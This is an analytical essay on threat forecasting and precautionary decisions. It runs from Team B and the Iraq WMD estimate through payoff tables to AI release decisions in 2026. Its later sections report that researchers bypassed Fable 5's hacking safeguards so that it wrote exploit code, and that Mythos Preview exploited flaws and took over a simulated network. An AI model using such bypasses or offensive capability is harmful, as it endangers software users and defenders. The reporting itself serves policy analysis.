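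*Team B*, an encyclopedia article, recounts how the panel's forecasts turned out. The panel described the Soviet economy as large and growing and expected it to pay for a rapid military expansion, but growth was already slowing. It thought the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real figure was 235. After most of the records became public, Garthoff concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates between 1974 and 1986 had also exaggerated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize, so the panel was right to suspect an error in the official estimates but wrong to think they were too low.

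Team B had a structure, and the CIA's primer now includes "Team A/Team B" among its techniques, but the method can't correct a biased choice of people. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* accepted that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also found that the panel on objectives represented "only one segment" of opinion. A panel of people who expected Soviet restraint, alongside the one that expected aggression, might have exposed weak arguments on both sides.

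The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the exercise, crediting it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror imaging still harms American assessments. That may be true, but analysts can't learn from the warning what to believe instead. The Soviet leaders could have differed from American ones in many ways, and the panel chose the most dangerous one. Farley holds the exercise partly responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its effect is hard to measure because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and other events also encouraged the build-up.

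### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in under three weeks, at the request of senators who wanted one before voting on a war. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed.

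The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Investigators then searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some of the work once sanctions ended. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons.

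Analysts wrongly assumed that Saddam was hiding banned weapons. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors for years, and because sanctions were ruining his country, he had a strong reason to prove he had no such weapons if that was true. But he also feared Iran and didn't want it to know how weak he had become. The analysts had partly mirror-imaged him, by supposing that a leader without these weapons would show the world he had none, as they would have done. They had previously made the opposite mistake, as inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had thought.

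The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the agencies hadn't used their formal methods for challenging an assumption like this, including red teams and devil's advocates. It also criticized "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty. For example, one analyst might write that Iraq probably had a production site, and another might then estimate the site's output as if it certainly existed.

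A structured technique might not have changed the answer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably still have led them to believe that Iraq had weapons, because the true explanation seemed so odd at the time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles before the war began. To illustrate Jervis's argument with invented numbers, if the inspectors had a 50% chance of missing any stockpiles that existed, an analyst who had been 90% sure of the weapons should have dropped to 82% after the inspections, and one who had been 70% sure should have dropped to 54%. Challenging the assumption early could have mattered mostly by lowering analysts' initial confidence.

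The estimate helped the administration make its case to Congress and the public, though President George W. Bush might have gone to war without it. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American service members. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, then called alternative analysis.

That law followed two opposite failures. Before 11 September 2001, agencies underestimated a real threat, a "failure of imagination" that the official commission criticized, and a year later they overestimated one that didn't exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how the public blames agencies for whichever error they made last, and call for measures of accuracy that could break the cycle. AI developers could face similar swings, since people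 will demand tighter thresholds after an attack and call them absurd after years without one.

### Whether the techniques improve judgment

The agencies adopted the techniques widely before anyone had tested them properly. In a 2016 review, Artner and colleagues at RAND looked for signs of structured techniques in 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014.

| Papers | Number examined | Used a structured technique |
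|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Analysts generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes in the papers that used a technique. In many of the others, they assumed that current trends would continue. Covering a wider range helps prepare officials for surprises. But the reviewers judged quality themselves, knew which papers had used a technique, and didn't check whether the forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for open-ended questions, for which they would have considered several scenarios anyway.

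Earlier experiments, which Artner and colleagues summarize, had mixed results. In 2000, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment with military analysts but had little effect in another. In 2004, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional background in intelligence. Assigning someone to play devil's advocate sometimes made a group more confident in the view it already held.

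In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a more careful test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. They trained a random half in ACH for half a day and told them to use it. All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5, 20, 30 and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, more than for any other tribe.

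Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. ACH made no visible difference, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. But the groups were small, so the result is compatible with ACH improving accuracy by almost 30 percentage points or reducing it by more than 20.

The analysts' notes show that only three of the 25 who used ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. Those who used ACH were better at noticing which evidence was diagnostic and more likely to check how their conclusion would change under different assumptions. But only five of the 25 followed the central rule of relying on evidence against each explanation, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

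Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. This group was also more prone to the error that Tversky and Koehler had found, in which dividing an event into parts raises the total probability people assign to it. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging them across analysts, improved accuracy. Averaging works because some people's mistakes cancel out other people's. If the errors are independent, the average of four estimates has half the random error of one. A developer could easily do the same with its own assessors' estimates.

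Together, six experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses show little or no overall benefit. In 2018 Welton Chang and three colleagues, including Mandel and Tetlock, suggested that structured techniques in general might disappoint partly because most biases have an opposite. An analyst warned only about overconfidence may become underconfident, and a study of more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts had already found the analysts too cautious. Team B overcorrected for mirror imaging in a similar way. The panel was determined not to see Soviet leaders as Americans and ended up exaggerating the difference.

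Chang and colleagues' other reason is noise, random variation in judgment between people, or in one person from day to day. Rating twelve pieces of evidence against four explanations takes 48 separate judgments, and two analysts may read "consistent" differently each time. One analyst might ask how likely a bioweapon maker is to know virology, and the other how likely someone who knows virology is to be making a bioweapon. The first probability is close to 100% and the second is close to zero.

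### The case for using them anyway

Defenders reply that critics are testing for the wrong thing. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning visible and defensible. A commander who can see the assumptions behind an assessment can decide how much to rely on it, and reviewers can later find out where it went wrong, neither of which is possible with a hunch. The veteran CIA analyst Jack Davis, quoted in the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, valued structured analysis as a safeguard against the hazards of private judgment, informal debate and a boss's opinion.

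This is a better argument than a claim of accuracy, and it fits the 2002 estimate, where a written list of assumptions might have stopped doubts from disappearing between one paper and the next. But a table is a useful record only if the analyst used it to reach the conclusion, and nine of the 25 analysts in the British experiment reached conclusions that didn't match their tables. Gustafson also suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British agencies foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine when France and Germany did not, but the Americans and British may also have had better sources.

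Heuer doubted that his method needed much testing. He wrote in 2010 that common sense was enough to show the value of starting with several explanations and looking for evidence against them. The steps sound sensible, but most analysts in the British experiment didn't carry them out as intended.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes using forecasting, with probabilities and precisely worded questions, to support methods such as scenarios and red teams without replacing them. For example, What If? analysis could supply the routes and indicators, and forecasters could estimate how likely each indicator is to appear by a certain date.

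Forecasts can then be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles would score 0.81, and someone who was 60% sure would score 0.36. Over many forecasts, the scores show who tends to be too confident. They are little help with the rarest attacks, because after ten years without one, forecasters who had put the yearly chance at 2% and at 0.1% would both have almost perfect average scores (0.0004 and 0.000001).

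## From a possible attack to a decision

Two forecasters can agree that an attack has a 1% chance of happening and still disagree about whether anyone should try to prevent it, because that decision also depends on what prevention would cost and how well it would work. People alarmed by a possible attack often skip those questions and conclude that we must act simply because the attack could happen.

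### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials worried that a Pakistani scientist had offered nuclear expertise to al-Qaeda. The journalist Ron Suskind reports Vice President Dick Cheney's reaction in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that this was a matter of response, not analysis. (Intelligence officials disputed other parts of Suskind's book, including its account of a plot against the New York subway.)

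Cheney was right that a 1% chance can be enough to act on. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, a 1% chance of it has an expected harm of $1 billion, so a precaution that reliably prevents it for $200 million is well worth the money. But someone who treats the attack as certain would pay up to $100 billion for the same precaution. They would also respond the same way to a 1% threat and a 90% threat, so they couldn't choose between the two if they had money for only one. Nor would they change their response if new evidence raised the chance from 1% to 50%.

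Most people who treat a conditional risk as the expected harm do so by accident, but officials who follow the one percent doctrine do so deliberately.

### Schneier's four objections

Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) criticizes imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He calls this an extension of the precautionary principle, which in its strong form means not doing something that might be dangerous until it is known to be safe. His four objections work well against most security scares but are harder to apply when a harm is irreversible, because people can't try something and then correct what goes wrong.

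His first objection is that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis. This still holds for irreversible harms, but irreversibility changes the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights would bring $4 billion of benefits, with a 2% chance that the model proves dangerous and does $100 billion of harm instead. Publishing now is worth $1.92 billion on average (98% of $4 billion, minus 2% of $100 billion). Six months of tests would show whether the model is dangerous but cost $1 billion in delayed benefits. Waiting is then worth $2.94 billion (98% of $3 billion), because the developer can cancel the release if the model is dangerous. If the developer could instead withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to $10 billion, publishing now would be worth $3.72 billion and waiting would be a mistake.

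Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers make anyone who proposes an action prove that the nightmare is impossible. He writes that people who propose a change should have to justify it, but he rejects a standard that nobody can meet. A higher standard makes sense for irreversible harms, since nobody gets to learn from the first failure, but it can still be achievable, like the aviation regulators' limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur.

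The third objection is that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies. In spring 2010, when ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace, people could argue that planes would crash if they flew and that transplant patients would die if they didn't. Schneier makes the same point about invading Iraq, which the United States had done based on a mistaken estimate. Irreversibility helps decide between policies only if just one of them risks irreversible harm. A six-month delay to a release is usually easier to recover from than a catastrophic attack, but if hospitals need the model to find their own security flaws, patients could die either way, and someone has to estimate how many would die in each case.

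Finally, Schneier complains that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. Ignorance about an irreversible harm can be a good reason to wait, but only if waiting will reduce that ignorance. In the example above, if the six months of tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only $0.94 billion, about half as much as publishing at once.

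### Three rules for one release

A developer can show the costs of both errors in a table. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at hacking. It can release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted defenders for a year, or withhold it. The invented figures below are net benefits to society over that year, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | No capable group attempts a catastrophic attack | A capable group attempts one |
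|---|---|---|
| Release | +4 | −100 |
| Restrict | +1 | −10 |
| Withhold | 0 | −5 |

Withholding the model still leaves a loss of $5 billion because attackers have other tools. A worst-actor thought experiment fills in only the right-hand column, and usually only its top entry.

The first rule is to choose the highest expected value. If p is the chance that a capable group makes the attempt:

Release = 4 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

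Restrict = 1 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

Withhold = −5 × p

With p at 1%, releasing the model is worth $2.96 billion, restricting it $0.89 billion, and withholding it −$0.05 billion, so the company should release it. Restricting becomes the best choice once p passes about 3.2%, and withholding becomes the best once p passes about 17%.

A company that minimizes its worst loss ignores p and compares only −100, −10 and −5. It withholds the model, and would do so even if the chance of an attempt were one in a million. In this example the one percent doctrine leads to the same choice, because treating an attempt as certain removes the left-hand column.

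The third rule limits precaution to catastrophes. Sunstein criticizes the broad precautionary principle because both action and inaction carry risks, which is much the same as Schneier's third objection. But he defends a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for extreme harms whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider what the precaution costs. In one simple version, the company rules out any choice that could lose more than $50 billion if another choice avoids such a loss at an acceptable cost. It then picks the remaining choice with the highest expected value. This rules out a full release, and the company restricts the model.

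The three rules give three different answers when applied to the same table. The next table shows how the answers change when one input changes, with p kept at 1% unless p is that input.

| Change | Highest expected value | Smallest worst loss | Precaution against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release | Withhold | Restrict |
| Chance of an attempt is 5% | Restrict | Withhold | Restrict |
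| An attempt after a full release costs $1 trillion | Restrict | Withhold | Restrict |
| Withholding leaves defenders exposed, so an attempt costs $12 billion | Release | Restrict | Restrict |
| A similar model is already public, so an attempt costs 100, 90 or 95 (release, restrict, withhold) | Release | Restrict | Release |

The last change matters most for real decisions. Once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, the worst loss is at least $50 billion whatever the company chooses. The company that takes precautions only against catastrophe therefore can't rule out any option, and decides by expected value instead.

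Precaution against catastrophe works like insurance. With the original figures, the company gives up about $2.1 billion in expected value to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Many people would accept that, because a catastrophe can do damage that a dollar figure doesn't capture. But if the chance were one in a million, the company would give up about $3 billion in benefits to prevent an expected $90,000 of harm. Even this rule therefore requires a rough estimate of the probability, if only to exclude absurdly small ones.

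### Preparing for the wrong attack

Focusing on one danger leaves less money and attention for others. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI companies concentrate too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, and Brobst thinks AI is most likely to help them kill more people this way.

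Brobst compares pairs of past attacks to show how much planning can matter. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14, and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. Brobst attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. He chose the pairs for their contrast, and the Paris attackers also worked in several coordinated teams, so the comparisons are only illustrations. But they do show that a conventional attack can become much deadlier without a new kind of weapon.

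Rare catastrophes may still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds 5% to a yearly toll of 8,000 deaths from conventional terrorism, or 400 deaths a year. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. If AI adds a one in 10,000 chance per year of such a pandemic, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, more than the 400 from conventional attacks. If it adds one in 100,000, the expected toll is only 100. The two are equal at one in 25,000, and no record of past attacks is long enough to show whether the real figure is above or below that.

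Companies don't have to settle this before they hire anyone, because they can compare how much good each possible new hire would do. A company with thirty specialists in weapons of mass destruction and none in conventional terrorism might prevent more deaths by hiring its first conventional specialist than by hiring a thirty-first specialist in weapons of mass destruction, even if pandemics make up most of the total risk. Brobst, who calls the work on mass-destruction weapons "laudable and understandable", asks for conventional specialists to be hired and for risk reviews to consider probability as well as magnitude.

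His other proposals would affect more innocent users. He wants stricter safeguards on translating technical manuals for weapons, and more cooperation with police to identify suspicious accounts even when their users haven't broken a company's rules. Soldiers, historians and collectors also read weapons manuals, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread faster. A filter for conventional threats would probably refuse many more legitimate requests for each attacker it stopped than a filter for pathogen questions would.

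### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose something close to the "restrict" row of the payoff table on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 large partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

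The decision didn't depend on an attacker as skilled as the state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia mentioned in the announcement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to working code that exploited it. Since the model supplied the skill, Anthropic could control only who had access to it.

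Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026), which rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low. Zhang's survey that month found no description of a cyberattacker in the policy, so the company had no threshold to apply and had to use its judgment.

The published evidence was unusually detailed but incomplete. Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, this test left out some of the browser's normal defences. In outside tests, the model took over a simulated company network with weak security, but it failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated test computer). The British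 government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also judged the model a step up from earlier ones.

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws that Anthropic said the model had found, because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports, which are short fingerprints that let readers confirm later that nobody has changed the documents.

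In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

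This supports the decision better than the announcement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, the ability in which Epoch AI found a clear jump. Neither source estimates how many people would have used the model that way. Anthropic reasoned mostly from capability, but it chose a response it could relax later.

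The restriction disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. Power, water and healthcare organizations were missing from the original group, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out, and joined only when Anthropic added about 150 organizations on 2 June. In May, members of Congress (2026) had asked the White House for a plan to give more trusted defenders access. Some of those left out accepted the delay, including the software developer Simon Willison, who called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

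The value of that time depends on how many flaws people fixed before comparable models spread. ERP Today reports that by June the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. The head start was also short. In early September OpenAI released Astra, which had crossed OpenAI's own Critical threshold for hacking. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider range of security professionals, with three levels of access.

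### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

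In the government's letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order restricted all foreign nationals, including, for example, a student in Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd because the department had cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, and it did not explain which military uses it feared.

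Amazon researchers prompted the order by reporting a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that with this method the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

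If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and withdrawing the models did little to stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. Officials may still have worried that one small gap could lead to a larger one, because a determined intelligence service would keep searching. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually discover a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found one, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

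The government published very little that could settle this. Bloomberg, not the department, made the letter public. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it, and whether other public models had the same capability. A month later, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The public record can't show that the order was baseless, because officials may have had secret evidence and Anthropic had a financial interest in playing down the danger. But the government asked people to accept a very costly precaution without showing them why it was needed.

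An unnamed official gave a different reason, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a better argument for a temporary restriction because the delay has a stated purpose and a point at which it could end. The argument would also have applied to any other company's model with similar abilities.

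Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other models. That argument also limits how much harm they could claim, since defenders could use those other models too. Fable's safeguards already blocked so much security work that they were a source of humour on launch day, according to the letter (Defense One, 2026). The defenders who lost most were probably the few with access to Mythos 5, although the order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

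Other users lost a product they had begun to rely on, and American AI companies may have lost some trust abroad. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how many customers this will affect.

The department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear what had changed the government's mind. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. By Anthropic's own account, the filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often,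 and these interruptions continued after the order ended.

Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least added capability. Such a score would help officials tell a minor bypass from a serious one, but like a severity score for software flaws, it doesn't measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

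Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes requiring the government to write down its evidence before it suspends a public model, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. These rules would have forced the department to answer the four members' questions almost at once. But the proposal would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", so officials couldn't act against an irreversible catastrophe until it had begun. If the finding instead had to state the expected harm, its probability and the restriction's drawbacks, officials could act earlier and Congress would have specific claims to dispute.
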